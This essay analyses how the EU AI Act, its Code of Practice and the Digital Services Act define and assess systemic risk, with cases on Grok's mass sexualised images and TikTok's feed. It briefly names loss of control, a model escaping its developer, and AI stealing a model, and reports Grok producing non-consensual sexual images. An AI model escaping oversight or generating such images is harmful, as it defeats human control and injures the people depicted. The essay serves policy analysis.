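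Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict market access and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). An open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) calls on the EU to verify what providers declare, including how much computation they use. Without such checks, a provider that understated its computation might escape the presumption in Article 51.

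### How new a risk has to be

Which risks a provider has to look for depends largely on the meaning of "specific to". Hacker and colleagues set out three possible readings. Under the first, the whole category of risk must be new. Under the second, the category can be old, but the risk must be significantly higher in the most advanced models. Under the third, it is enough that the risk comes from a capability that the most advanced models have, even if other models have it too.

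The readings give different results for two risks. Suppose older models give a would-be attacker slight help with a biological weapon and the newest give a lot, but old and new models produce false information equally often.

| Reading of "specific to" | Help with a biological weapon | False information |
|---|---|---|
| The category of risk is new | not specific | not specific |
| The risk is significantly higher in the most advanced models | specific | not specific |
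| The risk comes from a capability the most advanced models have | specific | specific |

Under the first reading, hardly any risk would qualify, because older models can also give some help with cyberattacks or weapons. Hacker and colleagues would like a definition as open as the third reading, but conclude that the second is correct. The second reading fits the Act's definition of risk as probability combined with severity, and recital 110, under which risk grows with capabilities. The third reading conflicts with the Commission's assumption, in its guidelines, that only the most advanced models have high-impact capabilities.

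On the second reading, a risk can be high in absolute terms and still not count as systemic if older models are just as risky. If most models could give the same help with a biological weapon in two years, that help would no longer be specific to the most advanced models, even though more people would have access to it.

Hacker and colleagues describe a similar "moving target" in the classification of models. A model once among the most advanced can lose its status when better ones appear, even if people use it as before. They also argue that less advanced models can cause systemic harm. Their examples include image models that turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes, and old AI systems that repeatedly fail in banks.

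The EU has since dealt with the first example by banning "nudifier" apps in the omnibus, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) announced. The ban applies from 2 December 2026. This supports the view that the Act doesn't need a wider definition of systemic risk to address every serious harm. But legislators can ban only practices they have already identified, while a duty to assess risks is meant to find harms earlier.

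### Whether the harm must be economic

A second dispute is over the meaning of "significant impact on the Union market". The phrase probably reflects the Act's legal basis, Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to harmonise rules for its internal market. On a narrow reading, a risk has to affect trade or other economic interests. The risk of a model misleading millions of voters might then fall outside the definition if it had no noticeable effect on any market.

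Hacker and colleagues prefer a broad reading. They regard the EU's market as a legal order that includes fundamental rights, so serious harm to those rights can itself be an impact on the market. The definition mentions a market impact "due to" negative effects on fundamental rights, but they concede that this wording is not conclusive, since it still seems to require a separate market impact. If every serious violation of rights counted automatically, it would be hard to say what the reference to the market added. The narrow reading has a bigger problem, though, because it would make the Act's mention of society as a whole largely redundant.

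### The case for a narrow scope

Hacker and colleagues themselves list several advantages of limiting the heaviest duties to a few models with a fixed threshold: companies know in advance whether the rules cover them, small companies avoid a disproportionate burden, and the Commission can concentrate on the most likely sources of systemic risk. Röttger and colleagues add that a test based on reach alone would cover more providers and could draw attention away from frontier capabilities, which some people consider the most critical. The regulator would then need experts on social harms as well as security.

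Hacker and colleagues accept these as reasons to limit the number of models covered, but not to define the risk narrowly. They propose that the Act define systemic risk broadly and state separately which models fall under Article 55. This would affect even the providers already covered. For example, the provider of the world's most popular model could no longer exclude false information from its systemic risks on the grounds that lesser models were just as unreliable.

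### Who decides what counts

Carey mainly criticizes the Act for making uncertainty about AI a permanent part of the law. The thresholds are based on past models and don't indicate which harm to expect from a model that reaches them. Carey compares this with EU fishing rules that set mesh sizes so that small fish could escape. Experts later questioned these rules because removing the largest fish left a poorer genetic stock. A rule based on early science can thus become outdated while still in force.

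Companies then fill in much of the content. Providers test their own models, and they were among the more than one thousand participants in drafting the Code of Practice. Carey expects providers to favour risks that engineers can measure, and notes that a draft of the Code moved risks to fundamental rights to a list for optional consideration. Carey partly accepts the counterargument that companies know their models best and that a detailed list in the Act would soon have been out of date, since the arrival of ChatGPT showed how poorly rigid categories can fit new technology. Carey still wants the EU to regulate these models.

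Palumbo objects on constitutional grounds. Under case law beginning with the *Meroni* judgment of 1958, the EU legislature may delegate technical decisions but not political ones, which involve wide discretion to balance conflicting interests. In a case about surveillance of the EU's sea borders, for example, the Court of Justice held that the legislature had to be involved in making rules that allowed border guards to seize ships and apprehend people, because those rules interfered seriously with fundamental rights. Palumbo argues that companies and the Commission also make political choices when they decide what protecting "society as a whole" requires.

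The strongest examples come from online platforms, which may restrict legal posts to reduce a systemic risk. Palumbo claims only that something similar could happen with AI models. A chatbot can work much like a search engine, so a provider that makes it refuse certain questions also limits what people can find out.

One defence is that the legislature itself created the duty to reduce risks and that the Digital Services Act requires platforms' measures to be reasonable and proportionate. Palumbo replies that these words are too flexible to settle the matter, because whoever judges how serious a risk is also decides what is proportionate. But the Court has never ruled on political discretion in risk-based regulation, so the argument extends principles from other kinds of cases.

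For AI, the strength of Palumbo's objection depends on the risk. Almost everyone agrees that a model should not help build a biological weapon, although providers still have to decide how many legitimate biology questions it should refuse as a precaution. People disagree far more about what counts as misleading political information. If the EU widened the definition as Hacker and colleagues propose, providers would have to make more of these contested decisions, which would strengthen the objection unless legislators settled some of them first.

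## The Code of Practice's six characteristics

The AI Act defines systemic risk in a single sentence, which is too little guidance for a company that has to search its own model for such risks. The most detailed official text is the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary. The Commission's overview, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

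That chapter is relevant only to models with systemic risk. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out ten commitments for the providers of these models and describes the nature of systemic risks in Appendix 1.2. Following the Code helps a provider show that it complies with the Act, but is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

### Three essential characteristics and six contributing ones

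The appendix begins with three essential characteristics, which are the three conditions in the Act's definition (specific to high-impact capabilities, a significant impact on the Union market, and spread at scale across the value chain). It then adds six contributing characteristics:

| Contributing characteristic | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Capability-dependent | The risk grows as models become more capable, or may appear only in the most capable ones |
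| Reach-dependent | The risk grows with the model's reach |
| High velocity | The risk can materialise quickly, possibly faster than mitigations can take effect |
| Compounding or cascading | The risk can set off chain reactions or other systemic risks |
| Difficult or impossible to reverse | The risk causes lasting changes that are permanent or take extraordinary effort, resources or time to repair |
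| Asymmetric impact | A few actors or events can trigger the risk, and the impact is out of proportion to their number |

None of the six characteristics is required. The Code gives them no weights and sets no minimum number, so a risk with only one of them may be systemic. To be systemic, a risk must also meet all three legal conditions, even if it has all six characteristics. Where the appendix is unclear, signatories should interpret it in light of the Act's definitions of systemic risk and of risk, which combines probability and severity.

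Counting how many characteristics a risk has would be misleading, because some of them overlap with the legal conditions. To meet the legal definition, a risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, which makes it almost automatically capability-dependent, so this characteristic adds very little. Reach-dependence is more informative. False information from a chatbot does more harm the more people use the chatbot, but a model that escapes its developer's control could do great harm before it has any customers.

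Whether velocity is high depends on the speed of the response, as it did for recalls. The wording on reversal also covers damage that can be repaired, if the repair takes "extraordinary" effort. If a cyberattack destroyed grid equipment that took two years to replace, the damage would probably qualify, even though power would eventually be restored. But the Code does not define "extraordinary" and has no equivalent of Safety Gate's six-month threshold.

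### How the list changed

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (November 2024) used a different list, with eight dimensions for describing a risk: its origin, the actors behind it, their intent, its novelty, the ratio of its probability to its severity, its velocity, its visibility and its course of events. Each dimension had several possible values. For example, velocity could be gradual, sudden or continuously changing, and a course of events could be linear, recursive, compound or cascading. The list did not include reversibility or asymmetry.

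A scheme like this can describe any risk, so it can't distinguish systemic risks from others. It fits a slow, visible, linear risk as well as a sudden chain reaction. The drafters had not yet settled on criteria for deciding whether a risk is systemic, and in the same draft they asked readers which ones to use.

The drafters received 354 responses to their survey and published a new version on 19 December. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) replaced the eight dimensions with "considerations", four of which concerned the nature of the risk: high velocity, compounding or cascading effects, irreversibility and asymmetric impact. The drafters said they had used these considerations to select their own list of risks and were offering them to companies as a starting point. They did not explain why they had chosen these four.

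So the characteristics began as a description of the drafters' own choices. Weapons and cyberattacks unsurprisingly fit them well, but this is only weak evidence that the characteristics would identify the right risks in a new case. The change also kept only one end of the old velocity scale, which is one reason for the objection that the list favours sudden harms.

The December draft also had three practical considerations: major international frameworks should recognise the risk, model providers should be able to assess it, and someone should already have shown that at least parts of it can be assessed. Appendix 1.2 of the final text omits these, probably rightly, because the lack of a test doesn't make a risk less systemic. It adds capability-dependence and reach-dependence instead. These resemble the first draft's "origin" dimension, whose examples were model capabilities and model distribution.

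In a note in the December draft, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, thought that some of the considerations about systemic risk might belong in its own guidelines instead of the Code. Its reason was that systemic risk has to mean the same thing for every provider, including those that don't sign. The considerations stayed in the Code. A company that has not signed is bound by the Act's definition but has not committed to using the six characteristics.

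The list of risks that every signatory must treat as systemic became shorter over the same period:

| Version | Risks on the list |
|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination |
| Second draft, December 2024 | cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of human oversight (now including automated AI research); large-scale harmful manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination |
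| Final Code, July 2025 | chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation |

The third draft, in March 2025, removed discrimination from the list. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights organisation, protested within days. Its *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) points out that the Act's definition includes fundamental rights and that recital 110 mentions discrimination. In a joint letter published by CDT (2025), civil society groups added that the draft now mentioned fundamental rights only for information and no longer gave companies a starting point for investigating. They thought this made the Code a poor model for a future standard.

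The final Code is a partial compromise. It does not return discrimination to the mandatory list, but it includes non-discrimination, privacy and freedom of expression among the examples that signatories "will draw upon" when they look for further risks. The third draft had made these optional.

The second draft also required signatories to consider single points of failure that arise when a whole system relies on a few models, but Appendix 1 of the final Code has no such entry. Its nearest equivalents are risks to critical sectors or infrastructure and, among the sources of risk, a model's number of business users. The omission is regrettable because dependence on a few models is the closest parallel to the hubs in a banking network.

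### From a candidate to a decision

The six characteristics have a formal role in one step of a longer process. Under Measure 2.1, the provider first lists risks that could come from its model and could be systemic. It looks for risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must consider what it knows about its own model and similar ones, including serious incidents and near misses.

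The provider then examines the nature of each candidate risk, using the essential and contributing characteristics, and the risk's sources, such as the model's capabilities, tendencies and distribution. It uses this analysis to decide which candidates are systemic.

Four specified risks bypass this selection, and the provider has to assess them in any case:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
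- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

For each risk it has identified, the provider writes scenarios of how the harm could occur (Measure 2.2). It gathers information, tests the model, works out the paths that lead to the harm, and estimates probability and severity (Measures 3.1 to 3.4). It also monitors the model after release (Measure 3.5).

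Measure 4.1 then requires the provider to set acceptance criteria, the rules for deciding whether a risk is low enough to proceed. For the four specified risks, these must be measurable tiers defined by what the model can do, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. For other risks, the provider can use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

Under Measure 4.2, the provider may proceed only if the risks are acceptable. If they are not, or if they will foreseeably soon become unacceptable, it must add safeguards, identify and analyse the risks again, and reassess whether they are acceptable. Where necessary, it must also restrict, withhold, withdraw or recall the model.

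If a provider drops a candidate risk at the selection stage, it develops no scenarios for that risk, does not estimate it and sets no acceptance criteria for it. The six characteristics therefore matter most for risks other than the four specified ones.

### Help with a biological attack and discrimination in hiring

Suppose a provider is about to release a new model. It considers whether the model could help someone carry out a biological attack, and whether employers who use it to select staff would end up discriminating. The six characteristics apply to these risks roughly as follows:

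| Characteristic | Help with a biological attack | Discrimination in hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Capability-dependent | yes, since better models can give more help | unclear, since older models are also biased |
| Reach-dependent | partly, since more users may include more attackers, but one is enough | yes, since more employers means more affected applicants |
| High velocity | slow to prepare, but an outbreak may spread quickly | mostly slow, though one update can change thousands of decisions overnight |
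| Compounding or cascading | yes, since an epidemic can overwhelm hospitals and interrupt supplies | possibly, since long unemployment makes the next rejection likelier |
| Difficult or impossible to reverse | yes, since the deaths are permanent | partly, since an employer can reconsider an application but may have filled the job |
| Asymmetric impact | yes, since a small group can harm very many people | yes, if one biased model counts as a single "event" |

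A provider has to assess the risk of a biological attack regardless of the table, because it is one of the four specified risks. Even a provider that is sure its model is harmless has to include this risk and then show that it is acceptable.

The characteristics can still improve the scenarios. Because preparation is slow, the provider may have weeks or months to notice suspicious requests and close an account. Once an outbreak has begun, closing the account achieves nothing. A scenario that separates preparation from outbreak shows that nearly all of the provider's safeguards have to work during preparation.

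The Code mentions human uplift studies, in which researchers compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help. Suppose 10% of volunteers complete a harmless stand-in task without the model and 25% complete it with the model. The Code covers models that "significantly" lower the barriers for attackers, but it gives no figure for what counts as significant. The provider has to decide whether 15 percentage points put the model in a higher tier, and has to justify its tiers to the AI Office.

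Discrimination in hiring is a candidate for systemic risk because non-discrimination is one of the Code's examples. The three legal conditions then matter more than the six characteristics. The risk can clearly spread across the value chain if hundreds of recruitment products contain the same model, and a significant impact on the market is at least plausible. The remaining condition, that the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, is harder to meet. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh read it as requiring the risk to be significantly higher in the most advanced models.

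Two careful providers could both follow Measure 2.1 and reach opposite conclusions about the same risk. One compares error rates and finds that its new model wrongly rejects older applicants 3 percentage points more often than younger ones, exactly as its old model did. It concludes that the risk isn't specific to advanced models and drops it. The other finds the same error rates but also looks at how employers use the models. Employers used the old model to sort applications, which they then read themselves. The new model is good enough to conduct interviews, so many employers let it reject people without any human involvement. The second provider keeps the risk on its list because, although the bias per decision hasn't changed, the new capabilities mean that it affects far more decisions.

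The contributing characteristics might decide such a case, and reach is the best argument for keeping the risk. Suppose an applicant applies to ten employers, each of which rejects 80% of applicants. If the employers judge independently, the chance that all ten reject the applicant is 0.8^10, or about 11%. If all ten use the same model and it gives the same verdict every time, they all reject the same people, so the chance rises to 80% even though each employer's rejection rate is unchanged.

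Hiring software is a high-risk use under the Act, so the companies that sell it will have their own duties from December 2027. A model provider might reasonably object that this makes the seller responsible, but a company that builds on someone else's model often cannot correct a bias inside it. Until those duties apply, if the model's provider drops the risk, applicants have to rely mainly on ordinary equality and data protection law.

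### The same concerns in other parts of the Code

Speed, spread and permanence also come up in several later steps, though mostly under other names. In the estimate of probability and severity, a cascade should make the severity higher. Suppose a cyberattack has a 1% chance of happening in a given year and would do €50 million of direct damage. It also has a 1 in 5 chance of spreading to other companies, which would cost another €2 billion. Counting only the direct damage, the expected loss is 1% of €50 million, or €0.5 million a year. With the spread, it is

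0.01 × (50 + 0.2 × 2,000) = €4.5 million,

nine times as much. The Code does not require this much detail, however. A provider may give its estimate in words, such as "moderate" or "critical", and a reader of that one word can't tell whether the provider followed the chain to its end.

Velocity is easier to overlook, because two harms can have the same probability and severity even if one unfolds in an hour and the other over a year. A risk assessment reflects this difference only if the provider also estimates how much of the harm it could prevent once the harm has started.

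The safety margin covers uncertainty, which is not one of the six characteristics. It has to allow for the possibility that the model will improve after the assessment, that the tests missed some of its abilities, and that people will get around the safeguards. For example, suppose a provider sets the start of a dangerous tier at 60 points on a test, and its model scores 50. If earlier tests underestimated similar models by up to 7 points, and the provider expects later improvements to add 5, the model could reach 62. The provider should then treat the model as already in the tier.

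The margin must also be "appropriate for the systemic risk". A provider could reasonably set a wider margin when the harm would be permanent, since it would have no chance to correct a mistake, but the Code doesn't specify this. For risks that nobody can yet assess fully, the Code refers to the precautionary principle, and signatories are expected to consider how quickly people are adopting models and how quickly the models are improving.

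Staged access limits a model's reach at first and keeps the decision to release it reversible. A provider can start with vetted users, initially keep the model's parameters unpublished, and admit more users as monitoring shows how people use the model. If something goes wrong in the first month, the provider can close a few hundred accounts. The Code suggests staged access as an example of a safety measure, so a provider may choose other appropriate safeguards.

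Irreversibility appears by name in the rules on serious incidents. The deadlines run from the moment the provider learns that its model was involved, directly or indirectly:

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
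| a person's death | 10 days |
| serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

A provider has five times as long to report a death as to report the permanent loss of part of a power grid. These deadlines make sense if their purpose is to warn authorities about harm that might spread. The first report must describe the chain of events that led to the incident, which could help an investigator trace a cascade. The provider must update its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and submit a final report within 60 days after that.

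The two-day deadline applies only to disruption that is both serious and irreversible, while Appendix 1.2 also includes damage that people can repair with extraordinary effort. If a cyberattack cut off a city's electricity for three days and engineers then restored it, the AI provider could argue that it had five days to report. But since nobody may know by the second day whether the damage is permanent, a cautious provider would report within two days anyway.

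Two days is also too long for the fastest harms; the run on Silicon Valley Bank was over sooner. Reporting can help other companies and governments prepare for the next incident, but the provider needs a faster way to stop the current one.

### What signatories disclose and what the AI Office asks

Outsiders often won't be able to tell whether a signatory has used the six characteristics. Each provider describes how it identified risks in a Model Report, which it normally sends to the AI Office by the time it puts the model on the market. A signatory has to publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and the summary needs only a high-level description of the results and safeguards. If a provider considered hiring discrimination as a possible systemic risk and then dropped it, the reasons may never become public.

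Companies publish some information about how they follow the Code. Two days before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect, Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, reported that OpenAI had outlined how its safety, security and transparency work matched the Code. Such an outline can show that a company has a process, but to judge how the company selected risks, a reader would also need a list of the risks it considered and rejected.

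METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, has published a sample safety framework for an imaginary developer, based mainly on this chapter of the Code. Its separate sections on identifying, analysing and accepting risks show how a company could turn the commitments into a policy. The sample is not evidence of what real signatories do, and METR warns that it may not fully comply with the Code.

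Signatories discuss the Code with the AI Office in a Signatory Taskforce, which the Office chairs. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* describes the taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, where members discussed how information about a model's real-world use could supplement pre-release tests. This information is especially relevant to reach and cascades, because a laboratory test can measure what a model can do but not how many businesses will come to depend on it.

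The Taskforce also discussed "marginal-risk clauses", which allow a company to change its safety approach if competitors release increasingly capable and possibly unsafe models, on the reasoning that its own model then adds little risk. The AI Office stressed that companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards.

The Office has good reason to be strict. Suppose five companies have such clauses and one releases a dangerous model. A second company then relaxes its rules because the danger already exists, and the other three can cite both companies to justify doing the same. Each release may add only a little risk, but the total keeps growing, and no company considers itself responsible for it.

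In August 2026, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). According to Mätzler, providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. The requests came soon after several widely reported hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

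Henna Virkkunen, the EU's commissioner for technology, described the questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how companies stop people, or AI itself, from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give to outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The Commission did not send these questions to some developers of the most advanced models, because it had already been in close contact with them. Euractiv reports that the requests to more than 30 companies concerned copyright.

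The topics Virkkunen named all concern safeguards and monitoring, which is a sensible place to begin, since a stolen model makes most other safeguards useless. She did not mention any question about how companies decide which risks are systemic, though the interview may not have covered everything in the requests. A provider could therefore give good answers on every topic she named and still have left an important risk off its list.

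The AI Office could examine how providers select risks, though the European Commission says the Office prefers to start with technical conversations with them. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* also describes stronger powers. The Office can bring in independent experts to evaluate a model and can demand access to its source code, and a company risks a fine for incomplete or misleading answers.

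If the Office used these powers against the provider that dropped hiring discrimination, it could show that the risk grows with reach, might cascade and is hard to reverse. The provider could accept this and reply that older models are just as biased. The six characteristics would support the Office's case but could not settle the dispute, which would depend on the words "specific to" in the Act.

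More detailed guidance is possible. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) analyses Commitment 8 of the Code, which concerns who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. It interprets the wording, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries and ends with a detailed checklist. A similar analysis of Appendix 1.2 could at least settle whether a biased model counts as one event or thousands, and whether a provider should judge a risk by its model's error rate or by what employers let the model decide.

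## The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's other law on systemic risk, starts from how many people use a service, whereas the AI Act starts from what a model can do. Under Article 33, the DSA's strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines with an average of at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission decides which services qualify, and its list, which Peers (2026) summarises in *Digital Services Act*, includes services run by Meta, Google, X, TikTok, Temu, Booking.com and Zalando. In August 2026 the Commission added Reddit and Roblox as platforms and ChatGPT as a search engine.

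### Four categories and no definition

These services must assess the systemic risks that stem from their design, from how they function or from how people use them. They have to do this at least once a year, and also before they launch any function likely to have a critical impact on the risks. Article 34, which Prighter's *Risk assessment* (2025) reproduces, lists four categories:

- the spread of illegal content
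- negative effects on fundamental rights, such as privacy, freedom of expression, non-discrimination and the rights of the child
- negative effects on civic debate, elections and public security
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being

The Act never defines what makes a risk systemic. Read literally, "any actual or foreseeable negative effects" on fundamental rights could include the effects of one cruel post about one person. In practice, whether a risk is treated as systemic depends largely on the size of the service. A forum with 44 million users could run the same recommendation algorithm as one with 46 million and do nearly the same harm, but it would have no duty under Article 34.

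Under Article 35, the platform must then reduce the risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures, such as redesigning a feature, changing its recommendation algorithm or moderating more strictly. Article 35 also lists labelling deepfakes, which may help against a faked political speech but does little for someone whose face has been put on a nude picture.

Most of the guidance on how to weigh a risk is in the recitals. According to recital 79, platforms should consider severity and probability, as in product safety law. They could ask whether the harm may affect many people, whether it may be irreversible, and how difficult it would be to restore the earlier situation. Under recital 80, the spread of illegal content may be a significant systemic risk if the content can travel rapidly and widely, for instance through accounts with a very large following. Article 34 itself requires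 platforms to analyse "potentially rapid and wide dissemination", so speed is in the binding text, while irreversibility appears only in a recital.

Counting people departs from the Safety Gate method, which grades the risk from one hammer regardless of how many the manufacturer sold. Suppose a feed gives each user an additional 1 in 10,000 chance per year of developing an eating disorder. The risk to each user is small, but with 45 million users, the feed would cause 4,500 additional cases a year, and under recital 79 this number is part of the severity.

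If extraordinary circumstances seriously threaten public security or public health in a significant part of the EU, Article 36 allows the Commission to order platforms to assess whether they contribute to the threat, take measures against it and report back. The platforms choose the measures, which last for up to three months and can be extended once by the same length. Legislators added the article in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine. It may help in a crisis that lasts for weeks, but it is less useful against a rumour that spreads widely in an afternoon, because the Commission first needs a recommendation from the European Board for Digital Services, the joint body of the national regulators.

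### Grok's images on X

The clearest test of these rules so far involves Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which also owned the social network X. Users can ask Grok's account on X to alter a picture, and it posts the result publicly. In late December 2025, Musk announced a function for editing any image on X with one click. Many users asked Grok to undress women and children in photographs or put them in sexual poses.

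Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, date the surge in Grok's image output to 31 December, when Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. Over the next nine days Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days. Conger and colleagues used two AI models to sort 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand, and conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of the total were sexualised images of women.

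The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* gives a higher figure. The Center, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January. It classed 65% of the sample as sexualised, which suggests a total of about 3 million, or 190 per minute. In 101 of the sampled images the person appeared to be a child, which suggests about 23,000 overall. Because the sample contained so few of these images, the true number could be anywhere between roughly 19,000 and 28,000 from sampling error alone.

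The two estimates differ partly because the Center also counted men and children. Its definition included people in swimwear, and it did not see the users' requests, so it could not tell how many of the people pictured had consented. Neither estimate shows how many people were affected, since one person may appear in hundreds of images. Even if the true figure were a tenth of the Center's, it would be very large.

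Tools for making such pictures existed before Grok. One of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, according to research that Conger and colleagues cite. At the average rate in the Center's estimate, Grok posted that many sexualised images in under four hours, though a video takes more work than a picture. An abuser using a separate app has to find it, upload a photo, save the result, post it somewhere and hope that people look. On X, a single request created the image and posted it where a large audience could see it. Other users probably also learned what to ask for by seeing the results.

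On 8 or 9 January, X limited the function on its platform to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. On 14 January it added technical restrictions on undressing real people. X could make these changes from its own servers, so the harm was as large as it was partly because X delayed. At the average rate, each day of delay added about 270,000 sexualised images. The restrictions did not cover Grok's own app and website, where users could still generate sexual images in private.

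### What X could and could not undo

X could withdraw the function and delete posts, but deletion was incomplete. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still on X on 15 January, and that images from some deleted posts could still be opened with a direct link. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June a Wired investigation found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes on Grok's website, including some of an American politician.

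Once someone has saved a picture, X can no longer remove it from circulation. This makes the harm harder to reverse the faster it spreads. Suppose each viewer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving a copy. After 100 views, the chance that at least one copy exists is

1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 10%,

and after 5,000 views it is over 99%. If the platform deletes the post within minutes, it may well prevent lasting harm. If it deletes the post a day later, the victim may have to live with the possibility that the picture will turn up again at any time.

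The distress and humiliation are also hard to repair. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes a lawsuit by three teenagers in Tennessee. They allege that abusers turned school yearbook and homecoming photos of one of them into sexual images and spread the images online. Even if a court awards damages, classmates who saw the images will remember them.

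All of these are harms to individuals, as with the hammer. The case for calling them systemic is that there are many of them, one function causes them all, and they may affect everyone else. If women stop posting photographs or speaking in public because any stranger can do this to them, the damage goes beyond the sum of the individual cases, and the image counts do not measure that wider effect.

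### The Commission's investigation

The European Commission opened formal proceedings on 26 January 2026, about four weeks after the surge began. Its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) sets out the questions, including whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its platform, such as illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to well-being. The Commission is also examining whether X carried out a separate risk assessment before it launched the functions, as Article 34 requires for changes with a critical impact. It added that the risks "seem to have materialised".

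The Commission also widened a 2023 investigation of X to examine its recommendation algorithms and its planned switch to a system based on Grok, according to The Brussels Times' *EU opens fresh probe into X over sexually explicit images*. The Commission can impose interim measures while the investigation runs.

X's published assessments will probably matter a great deal. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual reports had assessed Grok. One of them described child sexual abuse material as a "highly adversarial area" and still rated its spread as a low risk, because X considered its controls sufficient. Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a "related system" under Article 34, so X should have included it. This is convincing for the Grok account on X, whose pictures appeared on the platform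 itself. It is less obvious for the separate app, which people can use without ever opening X. (Vergnolle also writes of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The Center's figure is an estimate of sexualised images that appear to show children, and some of these may not meet the legal definition of abuse material.)

In early December 2026 the investigation was still open, and the Commission does not appear to have issued preliminary findings on Grok. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover and order changes. X could avoid a fine by offering binding commitments. The Commission had earlier fined X €120 million for breaking transparency rules, and the US government is supporting Musk's attempt to overturn that fine, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

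Other authorities have acted under other laws. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* describes data protection inquiries in Ireland and the United Kingdom and reports that some governments temporarily blocked Grok. Canada's privacy commissioner concluded in June that the deepfakes had broken Canadian law and that the company's changes did not go far enough, as Karadeglija (2026) reports in *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*.

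The AI Act's ban on "nudifier" systems closes one gap in the DSA, which deals mainly with the spread of fake intimate images on large platforms rather than with the AI systems that make them. The ban prohibits selling or using an AI system that generates realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without explicit consent (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of turnover, whichever is higher. Vergnolle doubts that adding provisions is better than enforcing existing ones. That doubt is reasonable for images posted on X, but the DSA offers little protection when someone makes images in a private app and sends them to a victim's classmates.

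### TikTok's feed

The DSA also covers harms that occur without a sudden surge. In November 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had breached the Act through the "rabbit hole effect" of its "For You" feed. Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) quotes the Commission's explanation that if a user repeatedly watches videos about weight loss or sadness, the algorithm treats this as interest and recommends more, which can harm the mental health of vulnerable adults and minors. In the Commission's view, TikTok did not adequately assess this risk or do enough to reduce it. TikTok disputes the findings.

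The same proceedings had already led to preliminary findings on addictive design in February and on the protection of minors in July, according to AiSeek's *EU Commission preliminarily finds TikTok in breach of DSA over feed risks* (2026). None of these is a final decision. Unlike the Grok function, the feed did not create an obvious emergency that began on a single day, so the Commission can still prevent most of the future harm even after a long investigation. With Grok, most of the images were online before the investigation started.

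### What platforms write in their assessments

Unlike AI providers under the Code, platforms have to publish their risk assessments. The first ones date from 2023 but became public only in late 2024. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) reviewed the reports of 19 services and found that many concentrated on what users post and neglected how the platform's design contributes to harm. Snap's report, for example, had seven pages on well-being but did not discuss how disappearing messages or recommending adults to minors might add to the risk. The reports also contained few figures and followed no common method.

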